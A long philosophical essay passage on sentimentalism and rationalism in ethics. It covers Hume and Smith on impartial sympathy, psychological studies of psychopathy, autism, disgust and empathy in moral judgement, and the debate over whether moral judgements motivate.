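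### Why be impartial?

Hume's reason for correcting partial sympathy is practical. He exaggerates when he says that we could never use language without correcting for our own situation, since words such as "near" and "my" depend on who is speaking and cause very little confusion. If "virtuous" meant "pleasing to me", people could still understand each other. But they would learn little from each other about whom to trust with money or choose as a friend, so a common standard is useful.

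A common standard needn't be impartial. Courtiers could agree to judge everybody by his usefulness to the king, and they would avoid contradictions just as well. Hume argues that the only interests that look the same to every spectator are those of the person being judged and of people connected with him. Yet the king's interest may look the same to every courtier. Hume could reply that when a courtier hears of a cruel landlord, he naturally sympathises with the tenants and not with the king. This is plausible, and it means Hume needs both sympathy and the convenience of a common standard to explain why we judge as we do.

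Hume's explanation works less well for a bias that everyone in the conversation shares. In a town where everybody despises the people across the river and never speaks to them, the townspeople would agree about who is virtuous and so have no contradictions to remove. Hume can say that distant people sometimes become acquaintances, but this matters only if somebody is likely to cross the river. A rationalist will say that the people on the other side matter morally whether or not anyone meets them.

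Some of Hume's own remarks make this worry more serious. Sayre-McCord quotes him as saying that when countries have conflicting interests, we judge a statesman by the good or harm he does to his own country, regardless of the harm he does to its rivals. Taylor discusses another passage, where Hume thinks that rules of justice would be useless between us and rational creatures too weak to make us feel the effects of their resentment. Taylor takes him to mean that such creatures couldn't claim rights for themselves, although we could choose to give them some. In both cases Hume leaves out those whose cooperation we don't need.

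Smith's account can do a little better. A man in the town who wants to deserve praise won't be content with his friends' praise if he knows that they share his prejudice. But he must first recognise it as a prejudice. If he thinks that the people across the river really are contemptible, the spectator he imagines will probably agree with him. Kauppinen says that the people around us partly shape our idea of how an impartial person would react.

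Sayre-McCord argues that both Hume and Smith expect a moral standard to pass its own test, so we can also criticise the town by asking whether we would approve, from the general point of view, of how its people judge. We would presumably disapprove if we considered everyone affected by their contempt, including those who suffer from it across the river. This criticism is reasonable, but we can make it only if we already count the people across the river. Sayre-McCord himself says that such a test gives no independent grounds for a standard.

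Convenience therefore explains well why people who live and talk together come to share a standard, but it does not explain well why that standard should protect outsiders they can safely ignore. In the case of outsiders, the claim that everyone counts equally looks more like a principle than a convenience. Clarke thought it was a principle of reason, but this doesn't prove him right. If a townsman denies that his contempt for outsiders is unreasonable, Clarke's argument from equity can't prove him wrong.

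### Are corrected judgements felt?

Whether the spectator's judgement about the benefactor abroad is itself a feeling is a separate question, and scholars disagree about what Hume thought.

Sayre-McCord separates feeling approval from judging that something merits approval. On his reading, it is correct to judge a trait a virtue if and only if the trait would win approval from the general point of view. He compares this with colour. A coat is blue if it looks a certain way to normal eyes in normal light, and someone can judge that it is blue in a dark room. So the spectator can still feel 8 units of approval for one man and 1 for the other while judging them equally good. There is good evidence for this in the *Treatise*, where Hume says that we blame a crime in ancient history as much as one committed nearby, because we know from reflection that the ancient crime would arouse as much disapproval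 if it were as close.

A person with no sympathy could apparently make such judgements too, just as a colour-blind man can learn from other people which coats are blue. Sayre-McCord could accept this, provided enough people have sympathy. But then moral judgement would depend on somebody's sympathy, not necessarily the judge's.

Cohon ties moral judgement more closely to the judge's own feelings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her interpretation, a moral belief is an idea copied from the feeling of approval or disapproval, somewhat as the idea of heat is copied from the sensation. The belief represents a character as having whatever quality we experience when we have the feeling. Someone who had never felt approval would then lack the idea, although he might still learn to use the word "virtuous" correctly. A person who has felt it can keep the belief after the feeling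 fades.

Forming such beliefs by sympathising with the people around the person we are judging could take a great deal of work. According to the encyclopedia, the judge has to sympathise with everyone who deals directly with that person, which for a prime minister means a great many people. Ben-Moshe, in *Hume's General Point of View*, suggests that spectators construct the point of view together, after each has sympathised with at least some of the people concerned. This is more manageable, but the spectators then have to rely on one another's reports, and deciding which reports to believe takes reasoning.

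The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives more weight to Hume's claim that approval is a kind of love. On her reading, we consider a man from the point of view of the people around him and feel a calm love for his character. This makes the corrected judgement a feeling, as one would expect from a sentimentalist. But her reading is hard to reconcile with what Hume says about stubborn sentiments, because someone who corrects only her language judges without feeling that love. Cohon's interpretation seems to fit Hume best, since it lets the spectator judge without feeling anything at the time and still explains why she needed feelings to learn what virtue is.

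### Repaying a miser

Even perfectly impartial sympathy gives the wrong result in some cases of justice. Suppose that a poor man repays a loan to a miser who will never spend the money. In invented figures again, the miser gains 1 unit of pleasure and the debtor's family loses 5. A spectator who sympathises fully with everyone involved is left with a net feeling of −4. She has no bias to correct, yet most people would still approve of the repayment.

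Hume knows that such cases are common. Judges take from the poor to give to the rich, he says, and hand over the earnings of hard-working people to wasters. If we considered each case by itself, breaking the law would be humane as often as following it. He holds that we approve of justice because the whole system of rules is useful. Taylor cites Hume's comparison of benevolent acts to the stones in a wall, each of which adds something by itself, and of just acts to the stones in a vault, which are useful only when all of them are in place.

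According to Taylor, Hume thinks that our untrained moral feelings support our partiality to our families and so can't produce justice. Self-interest first leads people to agree to leave one another's possessions alone. The rules then create a public interest, and when someone breaks them we sympathise with that interest as well as with the victims. Parents and politicians strengthen the resulting disapproval by praising honesty and condemning theft. A debtor may eventually repay a miser because he cares about honesty, although neither self-interest nor kindness would lead him to.

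Sympathy with the public may not be strong enough for this. Hume says that the imagination responds more to particular things than to general ones, and that vague objects hardly move our feelings. He uses this to argue that if sympathy can make us approve of justice, it can make us approve of generosity even more easily. But the same principle suggests that the debtor's hungry children will affect us more than the public does. Taylor notes that in the *Enquiry* Hume adds that our concern for the victim of an injustice helps to sustain our regard for the general good. This would help if the lender were a poor widow, but the miser hardly needs the money.

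Smith has a better candidate for the spectator's sympathy in the miser's resentment at not being repaid. Most people can imagine sharing it, since they would be angry with a borrower who kept their money even if they could afford to lose it. Hume would point out that they would be angry because the money is theirs, and he thinks nothing belongs to anyone until people have rules of property. Smith can explain why the spectator takes the miser's side once there are such rules, but it doesn't follow that we can use sympathy to decide which rules to have.

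Hume's general rules offer another way to explain her approval. Chamberlain argues that we approve automatically of any honest motive, because honesty is usually beneficial, and that repaying a miser is no exception. But the repayment is both a case of repaying a debt, which is usually useful, and a case of giving money to someone who will hoard it, which usually isn't. Kant had a similar difficulty with the man who makes false promises only in very specific circumstances. Hume can answer that the relevant type is repaying a debt, because nobody would lend money if each borrower could decide whether the lender deserved to have it back. That is a good answer, but the spectator has to work out what would happen if borrowers generally behaved like that before she can see that the public has any interest in the miser being repaid.

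## What experiments show about feeling and moral judgement

Hume and Smith supported their theories with everyday observations and stories from history. Psychologists have since tested some of the same claims on prisoners, students and children. They have asked whether people need feelings to make moral judgements, and whether people judge well when they follow their empathy. These questions need separate evidence, because someone might need feelings to judge at all and still judge badly by relying on them.

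### Psychopathic offenders and the teacher's permission

If moral judgement depends on feeling for other people, those who feel little for others should be bad at it. The obvious test is psychopathy, a personality disorder whose typical signs are superficial charm, guiltlessness, poor self-control and a lack of empathy.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested psychopaths with a task designed for children. A child hears about a pupil who misbehaves at school and has to say whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. From about the age of three, children say that talking in class would then be fine, but hitting someone would still be wrong. Psychologists call a transgression conventional if permission would make it acceptable, and moral if it wouldn't. Blair read eight stories to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders. The moral stories included a child hitting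 another child and a child smashing the school piano, while the conventional ones included a boy wearing a skirt and a pupil walking out of the classroom. The psychopaths failed to distinguish the two kinds of story, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did when explaining why an act was wrong.

Blair based his explanation on animals that stop attacking when an opponent shows submission. He suggested that humans react similarly to signs of distress, and that children who have this reaction come to find hitting bad even if a teacher allows it. A child without it would learn only that hitting is against the rules.

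That explanation predicts that psychopaths will treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit. But they said that neither would be acceptable even if a teacher allowed it. Blair suspected that they wanted to look reformed in the hope of early release. Levy (2013) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that one could just as well conclude that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral rule.

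In *Moral/conventional transgression distinction and psychopathy in conduct disordered adolescent offenders*, Dolan and Fullam (2010) gave the same eight stories to 115 boys in secure care or young offenders' institutions in England. They compared 45 boys with high psychopathy scores, 31 with medium scores and 39 with low scores. When the boys said whether the acts were acceptable and how bad they were, the three groups distinguished moral from conventional transgressions equally well. When the boys imagined that the teacher had given permission, the high scorers distinguished them less than the medium scorers did. Dolan and Fullam call this a partial replication, but it is rather weak, since a lack of empathy should make the high scorers differ most clearly from the low scorers.

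In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to look reformed. They told 109 prisoners that exactly half of the transgressions on a list would be wrong even if there were no rule against them, so a prisoner could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the list.

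Levy thinks this changed the task. He says the prisoners had to report what normal people would think, which an anthropologist can do for a culture whose morality she rejects. Knowing that half the items belonged in each category also helped them. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in their answers, as one might expect if they were working out how other people use words. The prisoners with the strongest emotional symptoms of psychopathy still did somewhat worse. Levy concludes that psychopaths can know the rules without believing that some of the acts are wrong.

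His distinction between knowing society's standards and sharing them can be tested by asking some people whether they personally find an action acceptable and others whether society would. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that did this with American online workers. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in what they think society's standards are. If so, asking only about society doesn't entirely remove the effect of psychopathy and can miss part of it.

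### What the pooled studies show

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total. It pooled two kinds of test and left out the moral/conventional task. In sacrificial dilemmas, participants say whether they would harm one person to save several, for example by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train. Tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development measure whether people justify their decisions by self-interest, by convention or by general principles. The paper also included a smaller analysis of questionnaires about which considerations people find morally relevant.

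They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

| What the test measures | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| Willingness to sacrifice one person for several | .16 |
| Less advanced moral reasoning | .10 (not statistically significant) |
| Concern about harm | −.26 |
| Concern about fairness | −.17 |
| Concern about purity | −.15 |
| Concern about authority | −.14 |
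| Concern about loyalty | −.07 (not statistically significant) |

The overall correlation in the main analysis, which covers the first two rows, was .14, so differences in psychopathy would account for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. This may be too high, because the average correlation was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

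The figure for sacrificial dilemmas is also hard to interpret. Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person as a sign of abnormal moral judgement. But many utilitarians would push the man off the footbridge, and nobody thinks they are unable to make moral judgements. Some researchers also ask people what they would do, although the philosophical question is what they think is right. Tassy and colleagues put both questions to 102 students in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to say it was acceptable.

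The questionnaires are better evidence for a theory based on sympathy, because the largest difference is in concern about harm. *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011) had already linked psychopathy among 222 male offenders to less support for preventing harm and for fairness, but not to less support for the other values. In the pooled results, support for most of the other values is lower too, and Marshall and colleagues warn that the difference for harm is not reliably larger than the rest. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* links psychopathy only slightly with people's judgements about hurting others, but more strongly with their judgements about frightening them. That fits Blair's idea that psychopaths respond too little to distress.

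These results rule out a simple theory on which psychopaths have no feeling for others and therefore can't judge morally. A sentimentalist can drop the claim that psychopaths have no feeling for others. Larsen (*Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired*, 2020) argues that researchers have wrongly treated psychopaths as people without emotions, when studies have found only weak to moderate differences. If psychopaths have somewhat weaker emotions, we should expect their moral judgements to be somewhat different, which is roughly what Marshall and colleagues found.

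Larsen's reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any small difference in judgement would fit it. Researchers would also need to measure how strongly the same people felt and check whether those with the weakest feelings judged most unusually. *Rational, emotional, or both* reports that offenders' total psychopathy scores had no meaningful relation to their moral decisions, but that separate features of psychopathy went with different patterns of decision. A total score may therefore hide opposite effects.

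Some sentimentalists would not accept even perfect answers from psychopaths as evidence against their view. Larsen recounts Prinz's story of Mary, who grows up alone without moral feelings and then shuts herself in a study to read the classics of moral philosophy. She learns which acts the books condemn, but Prinz says she has no moral beliefs until those acts disturb her. If he is right, a psychopath who sorts every story correctly may, like Mary, know which acts are condemned without having any moral beliefs. But Prinz can't use psychopaths' wrong answers to show that judgement requires feeling unless he would also count right answers against that claim.

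### Rules with feeling, and psychopaths who reason badly

Blair's theory leaves out rules. A child may be very upset to see a playmate fall off a swing, but she doesn't think that anyone has done wrong. Nichols (2002), in *Norms with feeling*, therefore argues that to tell moral from conventional transgressions, people need both information about which actions are forbidden and an emotional response to such actions. According to a review of his later book, *Sentimental Rules*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nichols thinks that psychopaths have the information but lack the emotional response.

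If Nichols is right, the emotion needn't involve victims. Breaking a rule of etiquette should seem more than conventional if the act is disgusting. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits at the table, among other cases. They judged the disgusting violations more serious than ordinary breaches of etiquette, and were less willing to say permission would make them acceptable. In a further experiment, people who were not easily disgusted were more likely to accept spitting if the host allowed it, although they too knew it was against the rules.

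This is a clever test because the rule against spitting stays the same while the strength of the feeling differs. It also creates a difficulty for Nichols, because most of us would hesitate to call a man immoral for spitting into his own glass, however disgusting we found it. If people treat his spitting as they treat hitting, the task probably measures something broader than moral judgement. Levy similarly criticises the task because whether a victim suffers, how serious an act is and whether someone can permit it don't always go together. Pinching someone hurts, but parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour is probably worse, and boxers can permit other people to hit them.

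The philosopher Heidi Maibom raises a different objection to using psychopaths as evidence for sentimentalism. In a 2005 paper, she argues that they also have trouble with practical reasoning. They attend to too little at once, fail to learn from punishment, and often neglect what they need to do to achieve their own aims. A Kantian can say that these problems explain any difficulty they have with morality, because a person needs some attention and consistency to notice that they couldn't want everyone to borrow money without intending to repay it.

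A card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues gave prisoners in 1987 illustrates the kind of failure she has in mind. The chance of losing money rose steadily, so a sensible player would stop after a while. Psychopathic prisoners played much longer than others and lost more. But they stopped early enough when the researchers showed them a record of their results and made them wait five seconds before each new card. A sentimentalist could say that they had kept playing because they weren't afraid enough of losing. The effect of the record and the pause counts somewhat against this, because both seem more likely to help someone notice a loss than to make him fear it.

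Still, Maibom's evidence shows that psychopaths have problems with both feeling and reasoning, but not which of these affects their moral judgements. And if their judgements differ as little from other people's as the pooled results suggest, there is no large effect for either theory to explain.

### Kennett on autism

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett observes that many autistic people find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling, yet are conscientious and care a great deal about doing right. Some work out explicit rules for treating other people well because they can't rely on an immediate sense of what others want. A psychopath, by contrast, may be quick to see what other people feel and use it to cheat them. Kennett concludes that psychopaths lack moral concern because they don't care about finding out what they have reason to do and acting on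 it, not because they lack empathy. She thinks this supports Kant's view of moral agency over Hume's.

In a study published in 1996, Blair gave autistic children the moral/conventional task. They distinguished moral from conventional transgressions even if they failed tests of understanding that another person has a false belief. This supports Kennett's claim that people can judge morally without being good at imagining other minds. But Blair thought the result also supported his own theory, because a child can be upset by crying without understanding much about the other person's beliefs.

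That is also the main weakness in her argument. Difficulty in reading other people is a lack of cognitive empathy, and an autistic woman who misses the signs that her friend is unhappy may be very distressed when he tells her. Later research suggests that many autistic people do share others' feelings. In a 2010 study, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues found that weak brain responses to a loved one's pain were associated with difficulty identifying one's own emotions, not with autism itself. That difficulty is common among autistic people, but many don't have it. The distinction between cognitive and affective empathy matters for psychopathy too. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025), a meta-analysis of psychopathy and two related traits, examines the two kinds of empathy separately.

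The philosopher Victoria McGeer has given another answer. She grants that some autistic people are moral without much empathy, but says that a different feeling moves them. They may strongly want order and want everyone to keep to the rules, and be upset when someone breaks them. Kennett could say that a wish for order is not yet a moral concern, since a man may want his books in order just as passionately. But she has to explain why her own "concern for reasons" isn't itself a feeling, since Hume would call it a calm passion. Her argument is therefore strong against someone who thinks that every moral agent needs the ability Smith describes to imagine other people's situations, but much weaker against sentimentalists who, like Prinz, don't rely on empathy.

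### Hypnosis, bad smells and bitter drinks

Other psychologists have tried to change people's moral judgements by changing their feelings. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005) hypnotised students and suggested that they would feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, "take" for some students and "often" for others. The students then read short stories containing one of the two words, and on average judged the conduct more harshly when the story contained their own word. One story was about Dan, a student representative who chooses discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. He has done nothing wrong, but some of the students who felt disgusted became suspicious of him, and one said he seemed to be up to something.

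In 2008, Simone Schnall and colleagues asked people for moral judgements near a bin sprayed with a foul-smelling liquid. These people judged more severely than people in clean air. In three other experiments, which used a filthy desk, a disgusting memory and a film clip, the effect appeared only in people who paid a lot of attention to their own bodily sensations. In a similar study, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave each of 57 students a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water, and those who had the bitter drink judged most severely.

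These effects have not held up well. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which researchers had made people feel disgust unrelated to what they were judging. On average, the disgust made judgements more severe by 0.11 of a standard deviation, a very small amount. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to −0.01. Eleven research groups later repeated the bitter drink experiment with 1,137 participants and found no reliable effect (Ghelfi et al., 2020).

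Before the correction, Landy and Goodwin found larger effects for tastes and smells than for other sources of disgust, but relying on that difference is risky because the bitter drink experiment failed to replicate. The result for Dan is also weaker than it looks. Students who read their word in his story still rated him, on average, close to the end of the scale that meant he had done nothing wrong. So a feeling unconnected with the act usually has little effect on a verdict, and there is hardly any evidence that it can create one.

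### Julie, Mark and the missing reasons

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haidt's theory draws not only on experiments with disgusting smells but also on a distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slow, conscious reasoning. He claims that most moral judgements come from quick flashes of feeling, and that people then reason mainly to defend those judgements, as a lawyer would, especially when somebody else disagrees. He thinks cheating makes us angry and suffering arouses our compassion because these reactions evolved to help our ancestors deal with threats and opportunities in social life, and that each culture then adjusts them.

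Haidt's best-known evidence is what he calls moral dumbfounding. In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong. An interviewer then answered each of their reasons by pointing to the story. If a student mentioned deformed babies, for instance, the interviewer mentioned the contraception. Many students ran out of reasons but still said it was wrong. Larsen describes another case from the study, about a person who cooks and eats discarded human flesh that someone had donated for research. The students reacted in much the same way, and some said things like "I know it's wrong, but I just can't come up with a reason why".

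Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that the students had run out of reasons. They found that most people who read about Julie and Mark didn't believe the sex would be harmless, despite what the story said. Others thought it wrong simply because it was incest, which is also a reason, though perhaps not a very informative one. Once the researchers set aside everyone who had either reason, almost nobody who condemned the act was left.

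Daniel Jacobson makes this point philosophically, arguing that Julie and Mark took a serious risk with their relationship, even if it turned out well. Someone who plays Russian roulette and survives has also done no harm, but we can still criticise them after learning that the chamber was empty. According to the encyclopedia, Mark might also feel awkward at Julie's wedding three years later. Students may have been responding to such risks without being able to say so at once. If so, reasoning afterwards would help them discover what had influenced them.

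Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people can agree with a reason on a questionnaire without having based their judgement on it. Many people who accepted that the act was wrong because it might cause harm didn't mention this reason themselves, or didn't apply the same principle to other risky activities. This is a fair criticism of Royzman's method, and it suggests that dumbfounding does occur in some people. But inconsistency doesn't show that feeling produced the judgement. Native speakers of English can tell that "a red big house" sounds wrong, and we don't usually conclude that they judge grammar by emotion, even though most of them can't state the rule or apply it consistently when they try.

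It is also hard to tell from Haidt's theory which flashes of feeling are moral. He and Björklund describe a sort of gauge in the brain that constantly registers liking and disliking. One objection, raised in the encyclopedia, is that we dislike many things, and are even angry about some, without thinking them immoral. Hume and Smith would have asked at least whether we still have the feeling when we set aside our own interests.

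### May's case for unconscious reasoning

The comparison with grammar is close to the view of Joshua May, who argued in a 2018 book that people usually reach moral verdicts by fast, unconscious reasoning. His evidence is that our judgements depend on general features of what people do, such as whether they meant to cause harm, how directly they were involved and whether they used physical force. In experiments by Liane Young and colleagues, for example, a woman puts white powder in a visitor's coffee. If she thinks it is poison and it turns out to be sugar, people judge her more harshly than if she thinks it is sugar and it turns out to be poison. People must take her beliefs into account to judge this way, though few would say they had consciously applied a principle about intentions.

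May also argues from the experiments on disgust. He thinks that if feelings had the leading role in moral judgement, changing people's feelings should have had more than a slight effect on their judgements. He follows Maibom in attributing psychopaths' difficulties to poor reasoning.

The encyclopedia's answer is that sentimentalists rely on the fact that we condemn the sort of thing that makes us angry anyway, and never relied mainly on moods caused by something else. Apes also get angry about some of these things, such as unfair treatment. On a rationalist view, it seems to be a coincidence that reasoning leads us to disapprove of the same things. The coffee study isn't much of a problem for sentimentalists either, because people may first work out what the woman believed and only then feel indignant, as Hume would have expected.

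The reply about moods is a good one. On Hume's theory, a bad smell gives a reader no reason to direct her disgust at Dan, because nothing connects him with the smell. Hume thought that one unpleasant feeling makes a similar one more likely, as when disappointment leads to anger. He might therefore have expected the smell to have a small effect on a judgement already being made, but not to produce a new verdict on an innocent man. A defender of Hume can say that the experiments were irrelevant, but psychologists who presented them as strong evidence for sentimentalism can't now say so.

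The argument about apes is less convincing. A rationalist can say that anger at unfair treatment evolved because unfair treatment is bad for its victims, which is also what makes it wrong. We also condemn many things that apes don't react to, such as tax fraud, and many people came to condemn slavery in countries they had never seen. A sentimentalist can explain those cases only by adding a lot of reasoning to the original anger.

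The experiments on intention don't show whether May or his opponents are right, because both sides agree that people begin by working out what someone did and why. They disagree about the last step, from "she believed it was poison" to "she acted wrongly". May thinks people take this step by applying a principle, while sentimentalists think they take it by feeling. To test this directly, researchers would have to remove people's emotional response to the act itself, leave their understanding of it intact, and see whether they still condemned it. Studies of psychopaths come closest to this, but psychopaths retain some feeling, and according to Maibom they don't reason normally either.

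### Sheri Summers and the waiting list

C. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) studied how empathy affects decisions about who gets help. Students listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a drug that could make her life more comfortable. The researchers told some students to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. All the students could then move her to the front of the waiting list, ahead of children who might need the drug more or have less time to live. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three quarters of those told to imagine her feelings.

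In another experiment in the same article, Batson and colleagues asked people what they thought of favouring somebody they felt for. Those who had done so agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral. Batson therefore treated empathy and justice as separate motives that can conflict. If this holds for the waiting list too, empathy did not distort many students' moral judgement, and they moved Sheri up while thinking that they shouldn't, as a parent might when using connections to help a child.

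Prinz uses Batson's results in his case against empathy. He adds that we empathise more easily with attractive people, and that shared distress is a weak motive when helping requires sacrifice. He thinks anger and guilt do more to make people oppose injustice. The psychologist Paul Bloom reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. A girl trapped in a well can attract more money than thousands of children who will die of preventable diseases, because nobody can feel what thousands of people feel. Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about people and working out how best to help them, without sharing their suffering.

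Some of the evidence for Bloom's spotlight is weaker than it used to look. Deborah Small and colleagues (2007) gave people the chance to donate part of five dollars they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. But Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about a thousand people and found practically no difference. A meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) estimated the overall effect of identifying a victim at a correlation of .05, much smaller than Bloom's argument would suggest.

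There is also evidence that people can partly control where they direct their empathy. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne (2011) found that people felt less compassion for eight suffering children than for one if they expected to be asked for money. Those who expected no request didn't show this drop. Apparently people sometimes hold back compassion because they foresee the financial cost. Critics of Bloom, such as the psychologist Jamil Zaki, conclude that empathy is not simply narrow, since people choose when to feel it and can learn to extend it. In Batson's experiment, nobody asked the students to imagine how the other children on the list felt, although Smith would have told them to do so before deciding.

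This works for a list of five children but not five thousand, because nobody can imagine that many lives one at a time, and someone who tried would need a way to combine the results. Bloom is right that we have to count at that scale. But we count children because we already care what happens to them, and compassion is a sentiment too. Bloom and Prinz both object to using one kind of feeling as a guide, but the feelings they propose instead also need correcting. People get angrier about an insult to a friend than about an injustice abroad, and their compassion for strangers is also uneven.

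### From causes to truth

Nearly all of these experiments study what causes people's verdicts. Even if researchers proved that every moral judgement begins with a flash of feeling, a rationalist such as Burnet could still say that the feeling responds to something already wrong, much as a chess player's sudden unease about a move may respond to a real weakness in her position. If May is right that people reach their verdicts by unconscious reasoning, an act could still be wrong because an impartial spectator would resent it, and people might be reasoning about what such a spectator would feel.

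Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, has tried to draw conclusions about what is right from the causes of our moral judgements. He argues from brain scans and reaction times that people who refuse to push the man off the footbridge are reacting emotionally, whereas those who would push him have reasoned consciously about the number of lives. He thinks we should therefore trust the refusal less. Guy Kahane replies that the quick answers are simply the intuitive ones, and that in other cases the intuitive answer is the utilitarian one. Even if Greene is right about the brain, his conclusion also depends on an assumption that brain scans can't establish, that it makes no moral difference whether you kill someone with your hands or by pulling a switch.

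Batson measured how much more often students moved Sheri Summers up the list when they had imagined her feelings. To call this a bias, we must also think that the other children's greater need should have counted for more than the students' closeness to Sheri. Most students in both groups would probably have agreed, but neither their agreement nor the feelings that produced it would prove them right.

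## Whether moral judgement must motivate

If Batson was right about his students, many of them moved Sheri Summers up the list while thinking that they shouldn't. This would not have surprised Hutcheson, who remarks in his 1728 book that we often do things we don't approve of and approve of things we don't do. He therefore thinks that someone who asks the reason for an action may be asking either of two questions.

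### Exciting and justifying reasons

Hutcheson calls a truth an exciting reason if it moves someone to act. For example, a man who loves luxury pursues wealth because it buys pleasures. He calls a truth a justifying reason if it leads people to approve of an action. We approve of a soldier who risks his life in a just war because he is protecting his fellow citizens.

Hutcheson argues that no truth can move a person to act unless it serves some affection they have. A hundred happy people have more happiness than one, but this won't move somebody who is indifferent to other people's happiness, just as knowing that a hundred stones are more than one won't move anybody to pile them up unless they want a heap. Justifying reasons likewise depend on the moral sense. We approve of pursuing the public good, but he thinks we can no more give a reason for this than for liking a pleasant fruit.

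Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, argues that Hutcheson's passage on exciting reasons is mainly a reply to Burnet, not a premise in his case against the rationalists. This seems correct, because a rationalist could agree that only affections move people and still hold that people discover what is right by reason. To refute the rationalist this way, Hutcheson would also need to claim that moral judgement itself moves people, and he doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the moral sense is the source of justifying reasons but not of exciting ones. For example, J. fits the skylight because he is kind, and other people approve of him for it.

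### Hume's argument from motivation

Hume does connect moral judgement with action, and he uses the connection against the rationalists.

1. Moral distinctions influence what people do.
2. Reason alone never influences what people do.
3. Therefore moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

Hume supports the claim that moral judgements can motivate by pointing out that teaching people moral rules would be useless if the rules had no effect on them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that he thinks people's moral judgements can affect what they do, not that people always act on them.

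Hume supports the claim about reason by considering the two kinds of reasoning he recognises. A merchant may work out by arithmetic how much she owes, but the total affects what she does only because she wants to settle the debt. Someone may learn from experience that a certain fruit is good for her, but she won't eat it for that reason unless she cares about her health. In both cases reasoning shows a person how to get what she already wants. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He adds that reason can't restrain a passion either, because that would take an opposing impulse, which reason can't produce. This is why he says it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. He thinks we can condemn such a preference, but only because we aren't indifferent to other people.

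Hume's argument is weakest in its use of the word "influence". The belief that a fruit is healthy influences people who want to be healthy. If moral judgements likewise influence us only with the help of a separate desire to be good, reason could produce them just as it produces the belief about the fruit. Hume therefore needs moral judgements to move us without such help, which is a much stronger claim than that moral teaching has some effect.

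### The modern argument

Philosophers today usually state the stronger claim openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives a version from Russ Shafer-Landau, though he rejects both premises.

1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an action right has some motivation to do it.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate anyone nor produce any state that does.
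3. Therefore moral judgements are not beliefs.

The claim about sincere judgement is called motivational internalism, and its opponents are called externalists. The claim about beliefs is a strong form of the Humean theory of motivation, whose basic form says only that belief never moves anyone without a desire or something similar. The conclusion is non-cognitivism. Eggers (2015) writes in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism* that many philosophers consider this the most powerful argument for non-cognitivism, though they disagree about whether Hume was a non-cognitivist himself.

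Humeans often defend their theory by comparing the "direction of fit" of beliefs and desires. Suppose J. believes that the skylight is watertight, and then water drips on his head. He ought to give up the belief. But if he wants the skylight to be watertight, the drip is no reason to stop wanting this, and he will probably fetch some sealant. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire leads us to try to make the world fit it. Humeans conclude that no state could be both a belief and a desire. Margaret Little replies that one state could have both directions of fit if they concerned different things. A good person might believe that somebody ought to mend the roof and, in the same state of mind, want it mended.

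Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. A moral judgement might combine a belief with a desire, and so still be partly a belief. Jon Tresan points out that it might even be entirely a belief. Perhaps we call a belief "moral" only if some motivation accompanies it, just as we call a man a husband only if he has a spouse. The motivation could then be separate from the belief, as the spouse is separate from the man.

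### From Ayer to Blackburn

Non-cognitivists accept the conclusion that moral judgements aren't beliefs and try to say what they are instead. A. J. Ayer held in 1936 that someone who says "stealing money is wrong" states no more than someone who says "stealing money" in a tone of horror. The words "is wrong" express what he called ethical feeling. The obvious objection, which Kauppinen repeats, is that we don't seem to have a special feeling every time we sincerely judge something wrong.

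Charles Stevenson paid more attention to what people do with moral words. On his account, "this is wrong" means roughly "I disapprove of this; do so as well". This explains how two people can agree on all the facts about J.'s neighbour and still have something to argue about, since each is trying to change the other's attitude.

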